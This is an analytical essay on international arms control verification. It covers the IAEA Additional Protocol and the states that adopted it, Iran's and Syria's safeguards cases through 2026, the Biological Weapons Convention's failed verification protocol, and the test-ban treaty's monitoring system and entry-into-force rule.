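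The IAEA must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice of a visit, with its reasons. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an ordinary inspection or to check its design, they can ask to see any other building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. This closes the gap that Iraq used at Al Tuwaitha, because two hours is too short to dismantle much equipment or remove its traces. If the visit concerns a question or inconsistency, the agency must first give the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the visit's purpose.

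Article 6 determines what inspectors may do. On a nuclear site they may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. At a factory they may also examine relevant production and shipping records. At a place the state has not declared, they begin with environmental samples, and may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not resolve the question.

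Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access, meaning arrangements that protect commercial secrets, meet safety and security requirements, or prevent the spread of information useful for making weapons. The arrangements must still let inspectors do what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the article does not list national security as a separate ground for such arrangements.

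Article 9 of the Additional Protocol covers sampling over a wide area, which might detect a secret plant whose location is unknown. Britain and Germany had doubted the method's reliability. The negotiators included the right in the text, but the IAEA may not use it until the Board has approved the method and its procedures.

**Articles 11 and 12** remove some practical obstacles. A state has three months to object to a new inspector, and must supply a visa valid for repeated visits over at least a year. **Article 16** lets the Board update the lists of activities and equipment that states must report. The European Union had wanted any addition to the equipment list to require a formal amendment, but under the adopted text, changes take effect four months after the Board's decision, without another ratification.

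### Where the new rights stop

In April 1997 an American official in Vienna said the measures were designed to give high confidence that a country had no secret weapons programme (Peterson (1997), in *Strengthened IAEA Safeguards System Approved*). But the Protocol limits where and when inspectors can go. They can visit an undeclared military base, for example, only if there is a question or inconsistency connected with the state's declaration. They must give a day's notice and start by taking samples, and the state may offer another place or method if it says it cannot admit them.

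The Protocol also forbids the IAEA to check the new declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Many governments thought that inspectors had applied the older rules too rigidly, and wanted them to use their judgment about each country when deciding what to visit. This approach saves money and reduces the burden on industry, but inspectors may never visit many of the places a state declares.

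The lists of reportable equipment omit dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, although the United States had wanted to include some of them. The lists also omit equipment for making the weapon itself rather than the nuclear material inside it. A state therefore need not declare a workshop that shapes high explosives for a bomb but has no nuclear material.

The Protocol gives inspectors more chances to find grounds for suspicion and an easier way to investigate them, but it still leaves enforcement to the Board and the Security Council.

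### Did reform need a shock?

The history before 1991 suggests that the reform owed much to the discoveries in Iraq. Former inspectors gave public warnings in 1981, but no comparable reform followed in the next decade. After the discoveries, the Board approved a proposal for earlier submission of design information within three months of receiving it. Rosenthal and colleagues note that Iraq's defeat left it unable to influence the IAEA's deliberations. In their account, the reform also owed much to other conditions, including American leadership, the crisis in North Korea, and South Africa's decision to join the NPT.

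But governments could have seen some of the weaknesses without Iraq's example. The late deadline for reporting new plants, for instance, was plain from the rules. The agency already had the legal authority for the Part 1 measures, and could have begun reading scientific journals systematically long before 1991. Chemical weapons negotiators had accepted in the 1980s that inspectors would need to reach undeclared places, and they had not needed an inspection failure to persuade them. The shock of Iraq seems to have contributed more political will than new ideas. Even so, the model agreement took six years to produce, and governments weakened several proposals along the way.

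Learning in this way was dangerous. Ordinary safeguards did not expose Iraq's programme, and if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, its scientists might have had years more to work on a bomb. In North Korea, the agency found the discrepancy but could not establish how much plutonium the country had made, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The reform also took effect slowly, because each country had to conclude its own protocol. According to the IAEA Bulletin, only eight protocols had entered into force by mid-December 1999.

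## Who accepted the Additional Protocol, and what happened in Iran

At the end of 1999, eight states had an Additional Protocol in force, and none of them belonged to the European Union or had nuclear weapons. By June 2026 the number had reached 146, but most of the growth came before 2012. The yearly figures below are based on the entry-into-force dates in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, which covers the period to the end of 2024. The IAEA counted 144 in June 2025, and the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) welcomed Guinea and Somalia as new members in 2026.

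| Period | New protocols in force, year by year | Total at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1999 | 1, 4, 3 | 8 |
| 2000–2004 | 3, 5, 3, 9, 23 | 51 |
| 2005–2010 | 8, 8, 11, 5, 8, 11 | 102 |
| 2011–2017 | 10, 5, 3, 2, 3, 2, 4 | 131 |
| 2018–2024 | 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 143 |
| 2025 to June 2026 | 1, 2 | 146 |

The table understates the early totals because the list uses the dates of current protocols for Britain and ten newer EU members, which all had earlier ones. The true total at the end of 2004 was about 62, not 51. By the end of 2010, only Britain and Croatia were missing from the count. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, counted 129 in October 2017, and Honduras and Thailand joined the following month.

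Ratification was slow even in countries that favoured the reform. Fourteen EU members signed in September 1998, and their protocols all took effect on 30 April 2004. The United States signed in June 1998, and its protocol took effect in January 2009. Libya and Iraq, which had both run secret weapons programmes, joined in 2006 and 2012, but by then Libya had given up its programme and Iraq had a new government.

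### The states that stayed out

At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Most of them have little or no nuclear material. The important exceptions are Brazil and Argentina, which can enrich uranium; Egypt, which is building its first nuclear power station; Saudi Arabia, which plans to build one; Syria; and Iran. Belarus runs two power reactors and signed a protocol in 2005, but had not brought it into force by the end of 2024. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons, also have no protocol.

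Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy rules out any further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states make progress on disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge design and its plans for a nuclear-powered submarine. Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's plants since the early 1990s through a joint agency, ABACC, and argue that this already gives other countries extra assurance. Egypt refuses new obligations while Israel remains outside the NPT. In talks on nuclear supply, Saudi Arabia and the United States disagreed for years over whether the kingdom would have to accept the protocol.

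Brazil's and Egypt's objections are mainly about what other countries do. Better protection for trade secrets might ease some of Brazil's worries, but no change to inspection procedures would answer Egypt's complaint about Israel.

### Attempts to make the protocol a requirement

Governments that wanted every state to adopt the protocol tried two approaches. One was to treat it as part of what the NPT already requires. The European Union still describes a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together as the "current verification standard under the NPT". But the NPT's members have never agreed to make the protocol compulsory. Their 2010 review conference only encouraged states to conclude one, and the IAEA's General Conference has called this a sovereign decision of each state in its resolutions.

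The other route was to restrict trade. In February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that, from 2005, only states with a protocol be allowed to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. This needed the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules by consensus. Brazil and Argentina, which the rule would have affected, are both members and could block it. In 2011 the group settled for a narrower condition that covers only enrichment and reprocessing technology. A state without a protocol can still qualify for the time being if it belongs to a regional inspection arrangement approved by the IAEA's Board, as Brazil and Argentina do.

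Individual suppliers have had more success. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015) notes that some states ratify to meet another country's conditions for nuclear cooperation. Australia requires non-nuclear-weapon states that buy its uranium to have a protocol. The United Arab Emirates accepted the same condition in its 2009 agreement with the United States, and its protocol took effect in December 2010. This leverage works only on countries that need foreign fuel or reactors and can't get them from another supplier on easier terms.

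### What the nuclear-weapon states accepted

All five nuclear-weapon states have protocols in force. China's took effect in 2002, France's in 2004, Russia's in 2007 and America's in 2009. Britain replaced its earlier protocol at the end of 2020, when it left the EU's nuclear arrangements. Each protocol contains only what the government chose to offer, and none puts the country's whole nuclear industry under inspection.

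The IAEA's conclusions about these five countries are correspondingly narrow. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency can say only that material in "selected facilities" stayed in peaceful use or that the state withdrew it from safeguards as its agreement allows. A non-nuclear-weapon state has no comparable right to withdraw material from safeguards to use it in weapons.

India, which is outside the NPT, has had a protocol since 2014. That protocol mainly covers export reports and practical matters such as visas, and gives inspectors no complementary access. Six of the 146 protocols belong to India and the five nuclear-weapon states, and the other 140 belong to states with comprehensive safeguards agreements.

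### What the IAEA can conclude with the protocol and without it

Each year the IAEA reports what it could verify in each group of countries. The wording depends on which agreements a state has accepted.

| Agreements in force | What the IAEA can conclude if it finds no problem |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, full evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
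| Comprehensive agreement and protocol, evaluation still under way | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement only | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement with the old exemption for small quantities | No conclusion |
| Nuclear-weapon state's voluntary agreement | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as permitted |

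The first of these, the "broader conclusion", also covers material that a state might have hidden. The IAEA draws it only if it finds no sign of diversion and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. According to the European Union, the IAEA's statement for 2025 included the broader conclusion for 75 states, slightly more than half of those with both agreements, while evaluation of the other 63 continued.

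Reaching the broader conclusion can take many years. Morocco's protocol took effect in April 2011, and the IAEA first drew the conclusion for Morocco in its statement for 2024. Events outside a state's control can also prevent it. The agency could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine declared, although they found no sign that anyone had diverted it.

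States have a practical reason to want the broader conclusion. Once the IAEA is confident that a country has no secret enrichment or reprocessing plant, it can reduce some routine inspections of ordinary reactor fuel, because a state that diverted the fuel would have nowhere to process it. The IAEA calls the resulting measures "integrated safeguards". It applied them in 69 non-nuclear-weapon states at the end of 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024).

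### Closing the small-quantities exemption, state by state

From 1974 the IAEA offered a small quantities protocol to states with very little nuclear material and none in a nuclear facility. The protocol suspended most of the inspection procedures in their comprehensive agreements. A state did not have to send an initial report, and the agency had no practical way to check that it qualified.

In September 2005 the Board of Governors adopted a stricter text. It requires a state to make an initial report, tell the IAEA as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, and admit inspectors. A state that has or plans a nuclear facility can no longer claim the exemption. But the Board could not impose this text on states that already had the old one, because each exemption was an agreement between the IAEA and that state.

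The agency therefore had to ask them individually. According to Nuclear Engineering International, 15 states still had the original text at the end of 2024. The IAEA reports that Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Zambia amended theirs between July 2024 and June 2025, and that Saudi Arabia's was cancelled. The Saudi case mattered most because the kingdom was building a research reactor and would soon have material worth inspecting.

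Persuasion worked here because most of these states had almost nothing to inspect, so the new text added little paperwork. The IAEA also gave the remaining states a reason to change by refusing to draw any conclusion about them. But the change was incomplete even after twenty years.

### Iran's first protocol, 2003 to 2006

Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement has been in force since 15 May 1974. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Inspectors then found that Iran had carried out nuclear work for years without reporting it. Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran signed an Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003 and agreed to apply it before ratification.

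This let inspectors visit workshops and research sites beyond the declared facilities. But Iran's parliament never ratified the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2006, when the Board of Governors voted to report the country to the UN Security Council.

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council, the one body that could have imposed the Additional Protocol on Iran, passed six resolutions on the country. They ordered Iran to suspend enrichment but only called on it to ratify the protocol, which left that choice to Iran.

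### The dispute over early design information

The Board's 1992 decision on early reporting of new facilities took effect through modified Code 3.1, a clause in each state's subsidiary arrangements. Iran accepted this clause in 2003. In 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old rule, which set the reporting deadline at 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and argued that its parliament had not ratified the change. The IAEA replied that a state cannot alter its subsidiary arrangements alone, because the safeguards agreement requires both sides to agree.

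The disagreement had practical consequences by September 2009, when Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, deep inside a mountain at Fordow near Qom, shortly before the American, British and French leaders revealed it publicly. Iran should have reported the plant when it decided to build it under the new rule, but could say it had reported early under the old one.

Iran resumed early reporting under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped again on 23 February 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that, among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement, only Iran does not follow the early-reporting clause. Since 2021, Iran has announced several new reactors without supplying their designs. It did not tell the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan until June 2025, days before war prevented the first inspection.

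The IAEA has the better legal argument, since a rule that either side could cancel would hardly be an agreement. But the Board made the change in 1992 through a subordinate document, without a new ratification. This route was attractive because it was fast, but it also gave Iran a pretext for treating the change as optional.

### The extra access in the 2015 nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. It began applying the protocol provisionally on 16 January 2016 and promised to seek ratification within eight years.

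The deal also gave inspectors rights that no other country had accepted. For 20 years they could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge rotors, and for 25 years they could monitor the production of uranium concentrate. These two activities were the parts of Iraq's programme that ordinary safeguards had left out. Inspectors could also visit Natanz daily and use instruments that measured enrichment levels continuously.

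Negotiators also added a deadline, which the protocol lacks, for settling disputes over access to undeclared places. If Iran and the IAEA could not settle a request for access within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had another seven days to advise on a solution. Five votes were enough, so the Western members and the EU could outvote Iran, Russia and China. Iran then had three days to comply. The process could take 24 days, much longer than the five days of a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Iran could not postpone an answer indefinitely.

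These rights depended on a political bargain. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran kept applying the protocol for almost three more years, until its parliament ordered the government to stop. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the protocol, providing early design reports and allowing the additional monitoring. Inspectors have not had access to the centrifuge workshops since, and the IAEA says it cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran has.

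### War and the loss of access

Inspections under the 1974 agreement continued at Iran's declared enrichment plants, where Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in 2021. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has produced such material. The IAEA estimated the stock at 440.9 kilograms as of 13 June 2025, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms. The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity.

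The agency had meanwhile spent six years asking about traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over these places violated its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons.

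On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran cancelled that agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's Board passed another resolution against Iran. Western governments held that the Security Council's earlier resolutions were by then back in force, but Iran, Russia and China rejected this.

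For some months Iran still admitted inspectors to facilities that the attacks had not hit, as the IAEA (2026) told its Board in March. This access ended when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in early June and in September.

Inspectors cannot say where the highly enriched uranium is. In February, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. The agency asked to check the contents, and Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack. Inspectors also do not know the exact location of the new Isfahan enrichment plant or whether it contains nuclear material.

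The Board was slow to use its strongest formal power. The Statute requires it to report a violation to the Security Council, but it repeatedly postponed doing so from June 2025 onwards to give Iran time to change course, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the vote as 23 in favour and three against (China, Russia and Niger), with eight abstentions. The Council met on the matter on 27 October, but China and Russia can veto any new sanctions, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) points out.

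### The positions in November 2026

When the Board met again on 18 November, the two sides disagreed about whether inspections were possible. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In a joint statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, they said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the damaged sites and that only Iran could end the deadlock.

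The IAEA was more conciliatory. In a report to its Board, it called for the lack of information to be corrected "with the utmost urgency" and invited Iran to consider gradual technical steps, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency has said throughout that the 1974 agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances.

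Iran blamed the attacks and continuing American threats. It said it would return to full inspections once conditions allowed, but warned that the United States, a member of the Board, would receive anything inspectors learned and might use it to choose targets. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. In Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador said that blaming his country reversed cause and effect. Ten days later, according to Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), the head of Iran's nuclear organisation added that the IAEA could not ask to inspect attacked sites while it refused to condemn the strikes.

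Iran's fear about targeting is reasonable, particularly for the uranium stock, because even a written report of its location would help an attacker. But that fear cannot explain Iran's failure to account for the uranium traces, because that failure began years before the first strike. Iran has also shown at Bushehr that it can receive inspectors in wartime when it chooses to. Its complaint about the IAEA's silence is weaker still, since the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said on the first day of the attacks in 2025 that nuclear facilities must never be attacked.

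### Voluntary access and binding obligations

Iran twice withdrew access it had granted voluntarily under the Additional Protocol, in 2006 after the Board reported Iran to the Security Council and in 2021 in response to American sanctions. Both times, it could respond to increased pressure from other governments by taking that access away. Because Iran had never ratified the protocol, stopping did not violate the protocol itself, and inspectors lost access to the workshops at once.

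Under the binding agreement, inspectors kept visiting the enrichment plants and measuring the uranium for more than four years after Iran abandoned the protocol, so they could account for nearly all of the uranium enriched to 60 percent just before the war. If Iran had been free to withdraw from those inspections too, it would probably have been tempted to do so in 2021.

But a binding obligation did not guarantee compliance. Iran failed to explain the uranium traces while the agreement was fully in force, and it has refused most inspections since the attacks. The agreement gave the Board legal grounds to find and report a violation, but no means to force Iran to admit inspectors. Ratifying the protocol would not have protected inspectors from air strikes either. Clearer rules on how to resume inspections after an attack might have helped, because the agency and Iran had to negotiate them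 in Cairo when the war damage and the threats were still recent.

### Syria's reactor and the inspection nobody demanded

On the day it reported Iran, the Board also closed its case on Syria, which had begun when Israel bombed a building near Deir ez-Zor, in the east of the country, in September 2007. Israel later described the building as a nearly finished nuclear reactor. Syria denied this and cleared the site. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and their samples contained uranium particles that did not match anything Syria had declared. Syria then refused further access to the site and to three other places possibly connected to it.

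Syria had no Additional Protocol, so the IAEA could not ask for complementary access. It could have requested a special inspection, but neither of two successive Directors General did. North Korea's refusal in 1993 had shown how such a request might end, and Syria had already removed much of the evidence at the main site. Still, a Syrian refusal would have forced the Board to deal with the matter years earlier.

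In 2011 the Board found Syria in violation without that step. It relied on the duty to report a new facility early, so the rule the Board had changed in 1992 at least provided the legal grounds. The Security Council took no action.

Inspectors got their answers only after the fall of the Assad government, which also opened Syria's chemical weapons sites. The Arms Control Association's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026) reports that they helped excavate the bombed site. According to Murphy's *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026), the IAEA judged the building "very likely" to have been a reactor and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal in Syria, most of it in fuel rods made there. The material had remained outside safeguards for at least 17 years after the bombing. It is now under IAEA oversight, but Syria still has no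 Additional Protocol. Farrey urged it to sign one in *Syria* (2026), a British statement to the Board.

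## Biological weapons and nuclear tests: verification that never arrived and a treaty that never took effect

Chemical and nuclear inspectors both work under treaties that took effect and gave them at least some access, so comparing only those two systems would hide how each approach can fail outright. Governments that postpone inspection rights may never agree on them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has been in force for half a century without inspectors. If governments write the rights in full first, they may never bring the treaty into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 contains detailed inspection rights, but nobody can use them because the treaty never took effect.

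### Why the biological ban had no inspections

In the 1960s diplomats in Geneva discussed chemical and biological weapons together. Britain suggested a separate biological treaty in 1968, because agreement on it looked easier. President Nixon renounced the American biological arsenal in 1969, and in 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a joint ban. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It covers 189 states, according to Prior (2026), *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*.

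The Convention requires no declarations and provides for no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a breach can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, and all members must cooperate if the Council decides to investigate. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The only formal complaint came in 2022, when Russia alleged that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were doing weapons work. Russia's proposal for an investigation received two votes in favour and three against, with ten abstentions.

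The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors on its territory, and Western governments did not think inspections were worth losing the treaty over. The United States had already decided to destroy its stocks whatever other countries did. Biological weapons seemed to have little military value, because germs act slowly and the wind can carry them back to the side that released them. If so, cheating would bring little advantage, and an unverified ban seemed better than none. A British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the final text left this out.

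Western governments held out for inspections of chemical weapons, which armies valued more than biological ones. The chemical treaty did include inspections, but it opened for signature almost 21 years after the biological one. In the meantime, no treaty stopped Iraq from building a chemical arsenal. If negotiators had insisted on biological inspections in 1972, they would probably have faced a similar wait.

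### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Convention and was one of the three governments that held its official copies, but it expanded its weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

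In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation under the Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no other government had the right to send inspectors. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed.

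Inspectors could have relied on evidence much easier to find than a hidden test tube. One plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, had fermenters that each held 20,000 litres. In the early 1990s American and Russian scientists mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military compound. A team with the right to carry out challenge inspections could have done the same work in 1979.

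In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States tried to settle their suspicions among themselves by agreeing to visits to each other's sites. Inspectors visited several civilian sites, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed in the mid-1990s.

### Attempts to add verification

Members began with voluntary reports, agreeing in 1986 to exchange information every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. They extended the list in 1991. Nobody checks the reports. According to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, 113 members submitted a report in the latest count and 74 of them kept it from the public, so only 39, about a fifth of all members, published one.

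The members' 1991 review conference also asked government experts to study verification from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 measures, including declarations, satellite images, sampling, interviews and inspections. The experts thought that no single measure was enough but that some combinations could be useful.

In September 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to draft a legally binding agreement. The group's mandate made conflicting demands. The measures were to be reliable and cover all relevant facilities, but also to be cheap and "as non-intrusive as possible" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*).

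The group negotiated from 1995 to 2001. The chairman's final draft of a protocol to the Convention had the same basic structure as the chemical treaty. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, allow visits to them and accept investigations when another member suspected a violation. It would also have created a permanent organisation to do this work.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He told the group that an approach that had worked for other weapons was "not a workable structure for biological weapons". His government believed the protocol would not improve its ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the members suspended their review conference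 for a year.

The protocol would have bound only the states that joined it, so other governments could have concluded it without the United States, but they stopped negotiating. Dando and Whitby note that some states that had seemed to be delaying the talks became keen supporters of verification after the American refusal made it unlikely. The refusal may therefore have allowed other governments that opposed the protocol to avoid saying so.

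Verification came up again in 2022, when the United States told the ninth review conference that members should explore what might work, including "possible verification measures". The conference created a working group on strengthening the Convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to build an AI system for verifying the ban. Software could compare reports, trade data and scientific papers, but Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that software cannot create a verification system the members have not agreed to.

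*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), by two staff members of the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that the working group had only five days of negotiation left after its August 2026 session. The group must make recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, to the next review conference, in 2027. Delegates had made most progress on a body to review scientific developments, and they still disagreed sharply about export controls. In December 2025 the draft recommendation on verification was to set up another working group. Accepting it would commit members only to further talks, more than half a century after they signed the ban.

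### Technical difficulty, secrecy and lost leverage

Biological weapons are harder to verify than chemical or nuclear ones. Nuclear inspectors can compare kilograms of plutonium with a state's accounts, but a laboratory can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a tiny sample within days. Quantity thresholds, like the 10 tonnes of thiodiglycol that trigger routine chemical inspections, would therefore make little sense for living organisms. A vaccine factory also uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant, and its staff can clean that equipment quickly.

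Iraq's case shows that inspectors can sometimes overcome this difficulty. UN inspectors uncovered a large biological programme there by checking records, purchases and equipment. They discovered that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria, of which its hospitals could have used only a small part. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, and after a senior official defected in August, it admitted putting them into weapons. The inspectors needed four years, even though the access rights that the Security Council imposed in 1991 were far broader than those the protocol would have given them.

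The American government also never seriously looked for a better method. Mahley wrote in 2010, in a passage that Dando and Whitby quote, that the protocol was never a priority for senior political leaders. American agencies found faults in other countries' proposals but did not develop alternatives. Dando and Whitby are not neutral, because they took part in a university project that supported the protocol, but Mahley is a stronger witness on this point because he delivered the American rejection himself. Technical difficulty justified modest expectations of the protocol, but it does not explain why the United States proposed nothing in its place.

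Supporters of the protocol had a more modest goal than Mahley assumed in objecting to it. They wanted members to become more open about relevant work so that confidence would grow over time, and did not expect inspectors to prove that a country had no weapons. In the statement, Mahley denied that the draft would achieve even this goal, but offered members no smaller package to consider.

Commercial secrecy is a more serious obstacle in biology than in chemistry, because a stolen culture can be grown into the product itself, while a stolen chemical sample may reveal a recipe. American drug companies opposed routine visits to their plants, whereas the chemical industry had supported the chemical weapons treaty. Still, the chemical negotiators had faced similar fears about trade secrets and answered them with managed access and limits on what inspectors could analyse. Secrecy was a good reason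 for biological negotiators to restrict inspectors' tools and visits, for example by keeping all samples on site, but not to do without inspectors.

The loss of leverage explains more. By 1995 the ban had been in force for twenty years, and a government that rejected the protocol kept everything it had gained from the Convention, including the other members' promise not to make biological weapons.

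Yet the members of the NPT had also lost that leverage by the 1990s, and the IAEA still obtained its Additional Protocol. Its main advantage over the biological negotiators was an experienced staff that could draft the new rules itself. The Biological Weapons Convention had no organisation of its own to keep working on the problem when governments lost interest. The United States also pressed for the nuclear reform but gave little attention to the biological one.

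### The finished system of the test-ban treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they kept testing underground. Negotiations on a complete ban began in the Conference on Disarmament in 1994. Negotiators wrote the verification rules into the treaty and its protocol before anyone signed, as they had for chemical weapons.

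The rules provide for an International Monitoring System of 337 facilities around the world. These include 170 seismic stations, which record ground vibrations, and 11 hydroacoustic stations, which detect sound from explosions in the oceans. Another 60 stations detect infrasound, which is too low for people to hear, and 80 collect radioactive particles from the air. Sixteen laboratories analyse samples. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses it and passes it on to governments. The governments decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

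If the data leave doubts, any member may request an on-site inspection. The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that is preparing to run the system, acknowledges that this is effectively a challenge inspection, though it is not called one, and the inspected state cannot refuse it. Negotiators argued about what evidence could support a request. Some states wanted to exclude national intelligence because they feared the countries with the best satellites would use it selectively. The United States insisted on including it and prevailed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ARTICLE IV*. A request may therefore draw on the network's data, national intelligence or both.

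The treaty's Executive Council has 96 hours to decide on an inspection, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. China had wanted a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes. The 30-vote rule lets 22 members block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or staying away. Under the chemical treaty, abstentions and absences help an inspection go ahead.

Once an inspection is approved, up to 40 inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. They can look for disturbed ground, measure aftershocks and sample for the radioactive gases that seep out after an underground explosion. Drilling requires approval by a majority of all the Council's members. An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can extend it by up to 70 more.

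### The 44 states that must all ratify

All of this depends on Article XIV. According to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*, the treaty enters into force 180 days after ratification by 44 named states, those that took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Other arms control treaties set a much lower bar:

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Opened for signature | Entered into force |
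|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 43, including Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States | July 1968 | March 1970 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 22, including the same three | April 1972 | March 1975 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 | January 1993 | April 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | All 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force |

China, Russia and Britain did not want to give up testing unless India, Pakistan and Israel did so too, and the list guaranteed that they would not have to. India objected strongly to the list and also wanted the treaty to commit the nuclear powers to disarmament. According to the Acronym Institute, France, Britain and the United States refused even to name curbs on weapons development as one of the treaty's aims.

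India blocked agreement on the treaty in Geneva, where every delegation had to consent. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), written for a federation of physicians who oppose nuclear weapons, dates the end of the talks to 9 August 1996. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which needed only a majority and adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to three. This bypassed India's veto over the text, but Article XIV still allowed India to prevent the treaty from entering into force.

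In July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), and 188 have signed it. But only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect have done so. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the other nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it either.

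The American Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Approval would have required a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that other countries' small tests could be detected and that American weapons would stay reliable without testing. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify. This raised the number of states that must still ratify before the treaty can take effect from eight to nine, although Russia remains a signatory and still hosts monitoring stations.

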